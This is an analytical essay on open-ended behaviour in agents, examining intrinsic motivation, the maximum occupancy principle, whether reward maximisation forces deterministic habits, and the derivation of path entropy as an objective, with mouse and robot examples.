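# Open-ended behaviour in agents with limited minds and bodies: what it means and how it could be formalised

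## The proposal and the terms it needs

Behaviour is open-ended if it neither stops at a final goal nor settles into a routine. Neuroscientists, roboticists and researchers in artificial life and machine learning all use the term, but not all in the same sense. They study agents, meaning anything that receives observations and chooses actions, whether an animal, a robot or a program. The standard explanation of an agent's behaviour is that it maximises a reward. Some researchers now think the explanation should not start with reward. They propose that behaviour is open-ended and limited only by what the agent can compute and what its body can do.

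Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, introduce the idea by contrasting a dishwashing robot with animals. The engineer who builds the robot has to choose a reward for it. This could be the number of clean dishes per minute, provided none of them break. But perhaps delicate glasses should count for more, and perhaps the robot should also be quiet and save energy, so the engineer ends up picking the weights more or less arbitrarily. If someone then moves the robot to a student canteen that has no delicate glasses, the reward no longer fits the job. The robot's behaviour also becomes more rigid as it learns. Animals, by contrast, explore once they have eaten, drunk and found shelter. Human newborns move their limbs with no clear aim, and monkeys give up rewards for information that brings them no reward.

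One of the review's examples is weaker than it looks. Moreno-Bote and colleagues write that rats prefer exploring mazes to staying in a home cage with free food, but the experiment they cite used mice. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave ten mice free food and water in a cage, connected the cage to a dark maze with 64 dead ends, and filmed them for seven hours. These mice spent less than half their time (44%) in the maze. That is still a lot given that the maze held no food or water for them, and it is close to the 47% for thirsty mice whose only water was in the maze. The mice were also most likely to enter the maze just after coming back from it. None of this shows that they explored for the sake of exploring, since an animal that knows its surroundings may eat better later. Moreno-Bote and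 colleagues accept that a reward maximiser will explore when exploring brings more reward in the long run.

### One objective, with drives and goals below it

Moreno-Bote and colleagues propose a hierarchy with a single permanent objective at the top, which the agent pursues by maximising an intrinsic reward. Below it are drives, which are temporary biological needs such as thirst, and below those are goals, which are plans with an end state, such as walking to one of two nearby wells. Goals can also form when no drive is active. After the animal drinks, the goal is complete and the thirst disappears, but the objective remains and will produce further drives and goals. Water and sugar are extrinsic rewards, which the animal seeks because they let it go on pursuing the objective. In standard theories, by contrast, reward is at the top and curiosity is a means to more of it.

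The proposal's main candidate for the objective is the maximum occupancy principle, under which agents act to keep their future sequences of actions and states as varied as possible. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* that rewards are a means to this end.

In this proposal, an agent's body and mind are boundary conditions. Embodiment means that an agent acts through a particular body, which determines what it can sense, do and survive. Bounded cognition means that its memory, computation and planning are limited. On this view, both restrict what the objective can produce but neither pushes the agent towards anything, much as the fixed ends of a guitar string restrict the notes it can sound but don't make it vibrate.

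### States, policies and entropy

The theory uses a standard model, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward function. A state must contain everything about the past that matters for what happens next. The agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each state.

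Take a mouse at a junction where it can turn left or right. The surprise of an action that has probability p is −ln p, so rare actions are more surprising. Entropy is the average surprise:

H = −Σ p ln p

A mouse that is equally likely to turn left or right at the junction has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). A mouse that always turns left has an entropy of 0, and one that turns left nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.33 nats.

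Agents also have to weigh the present against the future. The usual method is to multiply a reward that lies t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. The agent then maximises the expected value of this sum:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Now let the reward at each step be the entropy of the mouse's choice, and set γ to 0.9. A mouse that meets a junction at every step and always flips a coin collects 0.69 / (1 − 0.9), or about 6.9 nats. Suppose the mouse is dangerously thirsty. If it makes one more free choice and then dies, it collects only 0.69 nats, because death is a terminal state with no further choices. If it first walks one step down a corridor with no turnings, drinks, and then has free choices for ever, it collects nothing for the first step and 0.9 × 6.9, or about 6.2 nats, afterwards. An agent that maximises this sum will strongly favour the corridor, so it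 behaves purposefully even though the proposal rewards only variety and not drinking.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

In psychology, a student who does mathematics homework out of interest is intrinsically motivated, and a classmate who does it for the grade is extrinsically motivated. Moreno-Bote and colleagues replace this distinction with a formal test. A reward is extrinsic if it depends only on the state and the action, and intrinsic if it also depends on the agent's policy. It does not matter whether the signal comes from inside or outside the body, so sugar in the mouth and electrical stimulation of the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, are both extrinsic.

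Their standard example of an intrinsic reward is −ln π(a|s), the surprise of an action a in state s under the agent's own policy π. The mouse that chooses its turns by coin flip gets a reward of 0.69 for turning left. The mouse that turns left nine times in ten gets only 0.11 for turning left and 2.30 for turning right. So the reward for an action falls as the action becomes a habit, which cannot happen if the reward for each state and action is fixed in advance.

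The test does not quite fit the theories it is meant to cover. The maximum occupancy principle can also reward actions with unpredictable results, and in a world with fixed laws that unpredictability depends only on the state and the action, not on the policy. Empowerment, the most information an agent's actions can carry about its future states, does not depend on the policy either, because its definition already takes the maximum over all ways of choosing actions. Moreno-Bote and colleagues give it as an example of a policy-dependent reward, but Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that it is a property of the state, the available actions and the dynamics of the world. The simplest repair is to count a reward as intrinsic if it depends on the policy or on the transition probabilities of the agent's world. Even then, survival, which Moreno-Bote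 and colleagues mention as another possible top objective, looks extrinsic, since whether an animal is alive depends only on its state.

Other researchers distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic motivation differently. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) proposes classifying motivations by function: intrinsic ones lead to knowledge and skills, while extrinsic ones such as hunger lead to material resources. Belikov calls a reward intrinsic if the agent can compute it from its own observations alone, so the taste of sugar would seem to count. Two papers that both attribute a behaviour to "intrinsic reward" may therefore be making quite different claims.

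### Which goal selects the goal?

Moreno-Bote and colleagues also argue that there has to be a single objective at the top. Suppose an animal had several reward functions, one for food, one for safety and so on, each active at different times. Something must determine which one is active. If that is a higher reward function, something must determine when that one is active, and so on without end. They call this the "homungoalus" problem, a name taken from *The affective gradient hypothesis* (Shenhav, 2024). Amitai Shenhav, a psychologist, observed that his field can explain how people notice that they are straying from a goal, but not how someone writing a grant application came to have that goal instead of the goal of eating a snack. Moreno-Bote and colleagues answer that goals and drives come and go, but all serve one objective that is always active.

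The argument has the same gap as one of Aristotle's. Aristotle reasoned that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the series would have no limit and desire would be futile, and he concluded that there is a highest good. Elizabeth Anscombe objected, as reported in *The Argument for a Final End in Nicomachean Ethics 1. 1-2* (2026), that even if every chain of ends stops somewhere, the chains need not all stop at the same end, just as every bus route in a city has a last stop but the routes need not share one. The chapter defends Aristotle by reading the passage as advice that rational people do better to organise their lives around one final end. That defence may well work for Aristotle, but it doesn't help a theory that is meant to describe how mice behave.

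*Aristotle on the Best Good* (Vranas, 2005) explains that an end we pursue for nothing further need not be an end for which we pursue everything else. An animal might seek both food and novelty for their own sake, with neither serving the other. A chain of ends can also avoid being infinite by forming a circle, as when an animal moves to find food and eats to keep moving. Vranas proves that if there is an end that everything serves, and also an end that serves nothing else, then they are the same end, and it is the only one of its kind. But the proof assumes that there is an end that everything serves, which is what the regress argument was supposed to establish.

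The problem of conflict might supply the premise. *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (Hadi, 2026) describes a seminar in March 2026 at which Shenhav argued that objectives running in parallel need either a homunculus to arbitrate between them or conditions that are very hard to meet. Hadi asked whether a brain circuit could simply settle into one goal or another with no arbiter. Shenhav replied that such a circuit would need a ready-made response for every combination of environment and goal. This is a reasonable doubt about how well the circuit would work in real life, but it does not bring back the regress, because any fixed rule for resolving conflicts ends it, whether or not the rule amounts to an objective. Shenhav's own theory allows for this, since feelings about different outcomes can act on behaviour in parallel without first being converted to a common scale.

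Even if there is one objective, the regress argument cannot identify it. Shenhav answers the same regress with affect: people move towards states they expect to feel better in and away from states they expect to feel worse in. A single extrinsic reward function would also stop the regress if it sat at the top. Moreno-Bote and colleagues object to that option for other reasons, namely that behaviour would collapse into a few patterns and that nobody can say what the function is. They define their own objective as unique and immutable, so to that extent they stop the regress by stipulation.

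A better way to end the regress is to give a cause instead of another goal. Belikov notes that organisms do not get a reward function from nature, so evolution must have produced their preferences. Natural selection needs no further goal to explain it. But selection could have produced one objective or a dozen loosely coordinated ones, and we can only find out which by studying real animals. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) provides a little evidence. It trained artificial agents with the same body, network design and training budget on 20 different intrinsic objectives, including curiosity, entropy and competence, and compared their turning behaviour and internal activity with those of fruit flies walking on a ball. Skill discovery, in which an agent learns a set of distinct behaviours without any outside reward, matched the flies best. This is one species in one setting, and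 a good match does not prove that flies have a single objective. Still, the entropy objectives were tested and did not match the flies best.

### Four meanings of "open-ended"

Moreno-Bote and colleagues call the agent's problem open-ended because the agent takes future motivation into account and the problem doesn't require dividing time into episodes that end. Neither feature is unique to their proposal, since a discounted sum of ordinary extrinsic rewards can also run for ever. The agent's behaviour over that time is what matters, and calling that behaviour open-ended can mean at least four things. The mouse that flips a coin at every junction for ever is a useful test case.

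They may mean that behaviour stays varied and never settles into a routine. The coin-flipping mouse passes easily.

They may mean that behaviour never repeats. The mouse meets this condition with probability 1 if it only rules out an endless cycle, but not if it rules out repeating any stretch of behaviour. There are only 1,024 possible runs of ten turns, so any 1,025 such runs must include at least two that are identical.

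A more demanding idea of open-endedness requires novelty or skill to keep growing. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) says that no rigorous definition of open-endedness exists yet, and requires that an agent can keep acquiring useful information that sustains improvement. Another definition, which *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts from earlier work, requires products that an observer finds both new and learnable, which excludes television static. The mouse also fails, because an observer who knows that the coin is fair can learn nothing more from watching further turns.

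Finally, an agent may be open-ended because it revises its own set of options. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, reserve the word for organisms that rebuild their space of future possibilities instead of moving within a fixed one. This includes what they can sense, what they can act with, and the norms by which they count as doing well. The mouse does none of this. A Markov decision process is an awkward model for such rebuilding, because the modeller lists the states and actions at the start. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, go further and reject any goal given in advance. They argue that even a "universal" goal would not help, because whatever an agent did to achieve one part of it would work against another. For them, intelligence starts with forming the problems to be solved. If they are right, a top-level objective that cannot change limits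 how open-ended an agent can be.

The most direct result of the proposal is varied behaviour that never settles. An agent whose reward for an action shrinks as the action becomes habitual will keep some randomness wherever it has more than one possible action. Moreno-Bote and colleagues give the example of a gambler who maximises path variety, finds a giant roulette wheel with very many possible bets, and plays it for ever. The gambler's behaviour never settles, but the gambler need not develop any new skill or create any new kind of option. An argument is still needed to show that the proposal makes an agent with a finite memory and a body that can die open-ended in the three stronger meanings.

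## Whether a reward function fixes what an agent does

The main argument for looking beyond reward is that maximising it removes variety from behaviour. Moreno-Bote and colleagues write that an agent which maximises an extrinsic reward becomes more deterministic as it learns, until its policy has only one action for each state. For example, a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward for moving right ends up only running to the right. They argue that animals rarely get stuck like this, and that such repetition in people usually counts as a sign of a mental disorder. The theorem behind this argument is sound, but it holds only under conditions that animals often don't meet.

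### One action for each state

Suppose a mouse comes to the same junction again and again. There are two drops of water on the left and one on the right, and after drinking it always returns to the junction. If it turns left with probability p, it gets an average of 1 + p drops per visit. With a discount factor of 0.9 per visit, its total is

(1 + p) / (1 − 0.9) = 10(1 + p)

This comes to 15 if the mouse flips a coin, 19 if it turns left nine times in ten, and 20 if it always turns left. The total rises linearly with p, so any chance of turning right reduces the amount of water the mouse gets.

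The general proof works the same way. Let Q(s, a) be the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. An agent that randomises in state s gets a weighted average of the Q values of its actions, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. The agent therefore loses nothing by always taking an action with the highest Q. Because the state contains everything about the past that matters, the same action is still best the next time the agent is in that state. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) credits the result to work from the 1950s and 1960s by Richard Bellman and David Blackwell, among others.

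The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that the rewards and transition probabilities never change. Under these conditions, even a perfect memory doesn't help. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, starts from the infinite set of policies that may depend on everything the agent has seen and done. Some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is at least as good as any policy in that set. There are finitely many such deterministic policies, about a million if the agent has two choices at each of 20 junctions.

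A designer can also start from a policy and work backwards to a reward. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that a reward of +1 for the desired action in each state and −1 for every other action makes any chosen deterministic policy optimal. No other policy is optimal under that reward. A fixed reward can never single out a random policy in this way. If flipping a coin to choose between left and right is optimal, the two turns must be equally good, so always turning left is optimal too.

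That is a real limitation, but a deterministic policy can still produce varied behaviour. In a world with N states and no randomness, an agent with such a policy must return to an earlier state within N steps, and from then on it repeats itself. Forty yes-or-no features give about a trillion states, so at one step per second the agent could go about 35,000 years without repeating itself, although the policy that earns the most reward may not take such a long route. If the world is random, the agent may never fall into a cycle. The state can also include hunger and thirst. A mouse that eats when it is more hungry than thirsty, and otherwise drinks, has a deterministic policy, but its behaviour will seem random to a scientist who can't measure its hunger. Variable behaviour is therefore only weak evidence that an animal's policy is random.

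The theorem also describes the endpoint of learning, which an animal may never reach. Abel and colleagues criticise their field for treating learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop. They want researchers to study agents that keep adapting, and they quote Sutton and Barto's point, in their standard textbook, that an agent can try to maximise a quantity without ever succeeding.

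### When randomness pays

The simplest exception is a tie. If each side of the junction has one drop, every value of p gives the mouse the same total of 10. Ties may be common in real life. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, observe that if a rat only cares about finding food, all policies that are equally likely to find it are equivalent. Something other than the reward must then determine which of them the rat follows, such as habit, noise or a mild taste for variety.

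Moreno-Bote and colleagues present ties as a problem for reward maximisation. Their example is Buridan's donkey, which is equally hungry and thirsty, stands exactly between hay and water, and starves because it can't decide. But starving is worse than either option, so a donkey that maximised reward would choose one, and it could break the tie in any way.

Randomness can also be strictly better than any fixed habit. Suppose a mouse is in one of two dark rooms that it can't tell apart. One has its exit on the left and the other on the right, and a wrong turn leads back into the same room. A drop of water worth 1 is waiting outside, each failed attempt multiplies its value by 0.9, and the mouse can't remember its earlier attempts. If it always turns left, it gets out at once in one room and never in the other, for an average of 0.5. If it flips a coin each time, its expected reward V satisfies

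V = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V

which gives about 0.91. A mouse that can remember one attempt does slightly better without any randomness, by turning left and then right, for an average of 0.95. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) proves that an agent without memory never needs to randomise when its observation identifies the true state. This complicates the picture of bounded cognition as something that only restricts behaviour. A poor memory makes random turns the best policy here, even for a mouse that wants nothing but water.

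Opponents have a similar effect. Suppose the junction with two drops on the left and one on the right also has an owl, which learns the mouse's habits and waits on the side the mouse favours. The mouse gets nothing if it meets the owl, so always choosing the same side earns it nothing. If it turns left with probability one third, it gets an average of two thirds of a drop wherever the owl waits, and no other policy guarantees more. The mouse needs to randomise only if the owl adapts to its habits. If the owl simply waits wherever the mouse went last time, the mouse can avoid it by alternating.

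A cautious agent may randomise even without an opponent. In one of Grand-Clément's small examples, one action leads to a good state with probability p and the other leads there with probability 1 − p. An agent that doesn't know p and wants the best guarantee will choose by coin flip, because that gives it a half chance of reaching the good state whatever p is, while either action alone may give it no chance. Grand-Clément treats such problems as a kind of two-player game.

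Rewards that depend on the past weaken the theorem in a different way. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. It wants a high total but dislikes variance. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1. The second policy is better if the agent scores policies by subtracting more than twice the variance from the average total. The right choice then depends on the first reward, so no policy that ignores the past can make it. But if the state includes the first reward, every state again has a single best action.

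The same is true if rewards never stop changing. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a deterministic optimal policy still exists, although the best action in a given state may change over time. If the better dish changed sides according to the binary digits of π, a mouse that knew the digits would turn left and right in an order that never repeats, while one that didn't would have to keep checking both dishes. In both cases, the mouse's behaviour would never settle, but only because the rewards kept changing.

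Reward maximisers can therefore be as unpredictable as any animal when their memory is poor or their opponents are clever, but only while unpredictability earns them more reward. If they can tell the rooms apart, or the owl leaves, the best policy is again a fixed habit.

### What a reward can express

Defenders of reward also answer the charge of collapse by arguing that a simple reward can require complicated behaviour in a complicated world. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and all its abilities serve the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that only wants to be full still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and bluff other squirrels about the hiding places. Like Moreno-Bote and colleagues, they discuss a kitchen robot, but they draw nearly the opposite lesson. A robot rewarded only for cleanliness has to handle utensils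 in all sorts of conditions and perhaps persuade small children to make less mess. Many other rewards would lead it to much the same abilities, so the engineer's choice of weights may matter less than it seems.

Silver and colleagues' best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a board game, −1 for losing and nothing before the end. It discovered new opening sequences in Go and learned to play safe when ahead, without being rewarded for either. They expect agents in richer worlds to develop more such abilities, partly because those worlds contain far more to know than any agent can store. What an agent needs to learn then depends on its surroundings, just as a person born in the Arctic needs different knowledge from one born in Africa.

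This is a good reply to the claim that reward produces only simple behaviour. It is less convincing about what a squirrel does once it is full and has hidden enough nuts, unless the squirrel has another reward. AlphaZero is also limited evidence because the rules of Go never change.

*Reward is enough* is about the abilities that arise from pursuing one reward. The older reward hypothesis, due to Richard Sutton, is about which goals a reward can represent. It holds that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when this is true. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. A reward that depends only on the latest observation and action can represent the goal if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms:

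- Completeness: the agent can compare any two distributions, even if only to be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
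- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a discount factor and has no other effect.

The first four are the classic axioms of expected utility, and they are enough on their own if the reward may depend on the whole history. The fifth allows the agent to forget some of that history. All five can fail for ordinary goals. For example, Abel and colleagues doubt completeness because it may make no sense to compare a walk on the beach and a breakfast on a single scale.

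The last axiom can fail even for a mouse that passes two junctions in turn, whichever way it turns, and whose goal is to turn opposite ways at them. Whatever reward each turn at each junction earns, the rewards of the two good policies (left-right and right-left) add up to the same total as those of the two bad ones (left-left and right-right), because each pair contains every turn at every junction once. So the good policies can't both earn more than the bad ones. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, report a general version of this result: in any finite world, there is some division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no reward of this kind can express. The mouse's goal can be expressed by adding its last turn to the state and rewarding it for turning the other way.

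Memory doesn't help with goals that violate independence. Suppose a dishwashing robot may break at most one dish a day on average. Its fast program washes 100 dishes a day and breaks two, and its slow program washes 60 and breaks none, so it has to prefer the slow program. Now suppose a coin flip decides each day whether the robot is switched off for the day. The fast program then averages 50 dishes and one breakage, which is within the limit, while the slow one averages 30 dishes. The robot now prefers the fast program, and independence forbids this reversal. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with limits of this kind can also violate continuity. The limit also makes variety useful, since a robot that picks one of its two programs by coin flip each morning washes an average of 80 dishes a day and stays within the limit.

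Silver and colleagues regard methods with several objectives or special attitudes to risk as solutions to particular cases, and prefer a single reward number as the more general approach. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to them, disputes this. The robot's limit on breakages supports the reply, at least for goals that a designer states as hard limits on an average.

### Is entropy a reward?

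A reward in the usual sense can't represent the goal of maximising path entropy, because a preference for higher entropy violates the independence axiom. A mouse that always turns left has a path entropy of 0, and so does one that always turns right, so a mouse that maximises entropy is indifferent between the two policies. By independence, it should also be indifferent between always turning right and flipping a coin once to decide which way to turn from then on. But the coin flip gives a path entropy of ln 2, so the mouse prefers it. No reward for individual histories can reproduce this preference, even one that depends on the whole history, because variety is a property of the distribution over histories and not of any single history.

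One way round this is to change what counts as an action. Suppose the mouse chooses the probability of each turn at a junction, and a random device then makes the turn. The entropy of these probabilities depends only on the action the mouse chose, so it is an ordinary extrinsic reward and the theorem applies again. If the mouse from the first example receives its water plus this entropy in nats, its expected reward per visit is 1 + p + H(p), which is highest when p is e / (1 + e), or about 0.73. The mouse will use the same probabilities for ever, so its policy is as fixed as that of the mouse that always turns left, even though its turns stay unpredictable.

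Moreno-Bote and colleagues' central assumption is that a fixed extrinsic reward can't model an intrinsic motivation. This is true if the agent's action is the turn it makes, but not if its action is to set the odds of each turn, so the assumption depends partly on where the modeller draws the line between the agent and its world. Silver and colleagues count only the part that makes decisions as the agent, and everything else, including the body, as environment. Their definition might even let a signal from elsewhere in the brain count as reward if it measured how unusual the latest action was. But only a reward based on the policy itself requires real unpredictability. The brain signal would probably have to rely on past actions, and a mouse rewarded for whichever turn it had made less often could do well by strictly alternating.

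Amir and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining a goal more broadly, as a preference between distributions of experience that need not satisfy the axioms that would turn it into a reward. Maximising entropy is a goal in this sense. The collapse argument therefore shows that reward in the narrow sense can't make variety an end in itself, but it doesn't show that animals have that end.

### Rewards that change from one generation to the next

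Another way to avoid collapse is to let the reward function change. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, tested this on simulated creatures that eat, mate and die in a small physical world. The creatures all learn one shared policy, but each has its own weights for how rewarding it finds food, reproduction, coins and a few other things, which stay fixed for life. A mother compares the reward she has collected from each source with the amount expected by her age, based on her own mother's line. Her offspring inherit a slightly higher weight for that source if she collected more than expected, and a slightly lower one if she collected less. The weight for pain is the only one that stays the same across generations.

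The coins were useless, but the creatures started out valuing them fairly strongly, with a weight of 0.3. Up to 30 coins every ten seconds did no harm. At 50 or more, the creatures spent so much time collecting coins that the population always died out. Bailey then raised the supply steadily from 10 to well over 100. With fixed rewards, none of the 80 populations survived, whether or not they could learn or evolve, though learning postponed the collapse. When offspring inherited changes to the weights, without genetic evolution, 10 of 12 populations survived a fast rise in coins and 8 of 10 survived a slower one. The weight for coins fell to about 0.03 or 0.04.

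The weights could also rise. When each "coin" provided energy and made reproduction more likely, the weight on coins climbed to the maximum of 1 and the creatures came to depend on them. This happened even in a population that had never met such objects and started with almost no interest in them. But the method did not always keep populations alive. When Bailey added genetic evolution, 9 of 12 populations survived the slow rise in coins and none of 12 survived the fast one. Strongly poisonous coins in fast-growing numbers also killed all 12 populations that met them.

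These results show that adjustable rewards can help a population adapt in time, but not that a fixed reward is bound to fail. Bailey notes that the creatures could have earned more under their original rewards by collecting fewer coins, since they would have lived longer and eaten and reproduced more. They died out before they learned this. The creatures also choose their own goals only in a shallow sense, because a fixed rule adjusts the weights on a list of reward sources that Bailey wrote in advance. They can't come to value anything new that isn't on the list, and Bailey leaves open how to extend the list automatically.

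The experiment gives an example of how the regress of goals can end without a highest goal. No creature has survival as its objective, but creatures that waste time on coins have fewer offspring, so their tastes become rarer.

### Behaviour without an obvious reward

It is hard to establish whether real animals seek anything besides extrinsic reward. A sceptic can always propose a hidden reward, and the proposal will often fit, because any deterministic habit is optimal under some reward. Experiments can only rule out particular rewards, such as food or water. A behaviour can also be intrinsically motivated even if it evolved because it was useful, as nearly any behaviour may have. If mice evolved to like exploring because explorers found more food, a mouse may still explore because it likes exploring.

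According to Moreno-Bote and colleagues, monkeys work to find out about a coming reward even when the information can't change it, and will give up some reward to know. Their dopamine neurons respond to an informative cue much as they do to a drop of juice. The review doesn't include the amount of reward the monkeys gave up, and it may cite the wrong paper for this claim, since that paper's title is about patience in foraging. If the finding is right, these monkeys don't only maximise juice. They could still be maximising a hidden reward, because the cue itself may be pleasant, and a reward for seeing a cue is extrinsic by the review's own definition. It is also plausible that the preference evolved because animals in the wild can usually act on what they learn. The finding doesn't fit the maximum occupancy principle especially well either, since knowing the outcome early gives the monkeys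 no new actions to choose from.

The mice that Rosenberg and colleagues watched spent a long time in an empty maze, which hunger and thirst can't easily explain. A reward for novelty could explain it, and so could an evolved tendency to keep track of escape routes. Moreno-Bote and colleagues mention a similar case in zebrafish, which keep moving although prey is nearby and every place is about equally rewarding. The fish may be checking for danger or better hunting. Indifference between staying and going can't alone explain the movement, because moving uses energy.

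*Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* (Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues, 2023), a study of dopamine in mice, comes closer to testing a mechanism. The researchers recorded mice exploring an open arena without any explicit reward and divided their movement into short units such as rearing or running. According to a review by Moreno-Bote and colleagues, bursts of dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in selecting actions, coincided with these units at random. When a burst accompanied a unit, the mouse became more likely to repeat that movement, and the sequences of movement that followed became more varied. The review suggests that dopamine may encode how surprising an action is and so act as an intrinsic reward.

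The summary itself gives a reason to doubt that dopamine encodes surprise. If it did, dopamine should be highest for the units that the mouse rarely performs, so it would not coincide with units at random. An internal reward signal that strengthens whatever the mouse has just done would explain the repetition equally well, and the extra variety might come from a general increase in arousal. Random reinforcement could also be useful, since it would lead a mouse to practise different movements without anyone rewarding it. To support the surprise account, researchers would need to show that the dopamine bursts shrink as a movement becomes habitual.

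The evidence suggests that people seek novelty. Moreno-Bote and colleagues cite *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that adults keep exploring even as the returns diminish and the costs rise. They also cite work showing that children choose harder games when they play for fun than when they try to win. But the adults might be hoping to find something better, and the children might be practising. Even if people do want novelty, it is a different objective from entropy. How new something is depends on what a person has already seen, so if the state includes that record, novelty becomes an extrinsic reward by the formal test.

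An experiment could tell the two apart by making variety reduce a mouse's reward over a long period. A mouse that wants information will check the poorer of two dishes less and less often once it has learned that they never change. If it wants variety for its own sake, as in the example with odds of 0.73, it will keep giving up about a quarter of a drop per visit for the rest of its life.

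## Maximising the variety of future paths

An animal that wants variety for its own sake still has to decide how much to give up now to have more later. The maximum occupancy principle turns this trade-off into a problem with an exact solution. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues start from a few conditions on what it means to "occupy" the space of possible paths. They derive a measure of occupancy from these conditions, find the policy that maximises it, and test the resulting agents in simulations.

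### Why the measure is entropy

Suppose an agent takes a step that had probability p, given its own policy and the laws of its world. Call the occupancy it gains C(p). Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues impose four conditions:

- The gain depends only on p.
- Unlikely steps gain more than likely ones, so C falls as p rises.
- C is smooth, in the sense that its slope never jumps.
- Occupancy adds up over time. The expected gain from a two-step path, counted as a single event, equals the expected gain from its first step plus the expected gain from its second.

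Additivity, which requires a path's value to equal the sum of the values of its turns, narrows the choice of measure the most. If a mouse flips a coin at each of two junctions, each of its four possible paths has a probability of 1/4. The measure C(p) = 1 − p meets the other three conditions but isn't additive, because it assigns 0.75 to the whole path and 0.5 to each turn, or 1 in total. The measure C(p) = −ln p assigns ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats to the path and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats to each turn, so the values of the two turns add up to the value of the path.

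The proof that nothing else works, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues give in an appendix, starts with a step that is certain. Taking it twice is also certain, so C(1) = C(1) + C(1), and C(1) must be 0. Now suppose the agent goes on with probability t and otherwise reaches a dead end, and that if it goes on, it takes one of n equally likely options. Each of these n paths has probability t/n, and additivity requires

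C(t/n) = C(t) + C(1/n)

Differentiating both sides with respect to t shows that the product of a probability and the slope of C at that probability is the same at t as at t/n. By multiplying and dividing by whole numbers, we can get from any probability as close as we like to any other, so this product must be the same everywhere. It is negative because C falls, so call it −k. The only function with this property and with C(1) = 0 is

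C(p) = −k ln p

The average of this gain is entropy multiplied by a constant. This also holds with a discount factor γ, if we read γ as the chance that a path continues for another step.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this the only reasonable way to formalise their principle. That is true if the gain depends only on p, which is a stronger condition than it looks. The gain then can't depend on whether the agent has taken the step before, or on how much the result differs from the alternatives. So an agent can "occupy" path space without doing anything new. If it has chosen at random among the same four doors a million times, it gains as much from its next choice as from its first.

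### The value function and the best policy

The probability of a step is the probability that the agent picks the action, π(a|s), times the probability that the action leads to the next state, p(s′|s, a). The logarithm splits the gain into two terms, to which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues give separate weights, α and β. The value of starting in state s is then the expected discounted sum

V_π(s) = E[ Σ γ^t ( α H(A|s_t) + β H(S′|s_t, a_t) ) ]

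Here H(A|s) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in state s, and H(S′|s, a) is the entropy of the next state after it takes action a. The weight α must be positive, and β can be zero or more.

The theorem gives both terms the same weight, so allowing unequal weights is an addition. Most of the experiments use α = 1 and β = 0, which means, as Kiefer (2025) points out in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, that the agents in effect maximise only the entropy of their actions. This makes no difference in a deterministic world, where the next-state entropy is always zero.

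Because gains add up, we can write the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that may follow it. This is the Bellman equation:

V_π(s) = α H(A|s) + Σ_a π(a|s) [ β H(S′|s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) V_π(s′) ]

The square brackets contain what action a is worth apart from the variety of the choice itself. Call this Q(s, a). The agent has to find the probabilities that maximise the average of Q plus α times the entropy of its choice. If it could gain by moving a little probability from one action to another, its policy would not be optimal yet. At the optimum, Q(s, a) − α ln π(a|s) must therefore be the same for every action, which gives

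π*(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Z(s)

Z(s) is the sum of the exponentials over all available actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The mouse that chose the better dish 73% of the time followed the same rule, with water in place of future variety. Putting this policy back into the Bellman equation gives

V*(s) = α ln Z(s)

Each state has one such equation, which contains the values of other states. The solution method starts with every value at zero, computes the right-hand sides, uses the results as the new values, and repeats until no value changes by more than 0.001. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the values always converge to the same limit, whatever the starting values. For example, if a state has four actions that all lead back to it and γ is 0.9, its value goes from 0 to 1.39, 2.63, 3.76 and so on towards 13.86, and the calculation stops after about 70 rounds.

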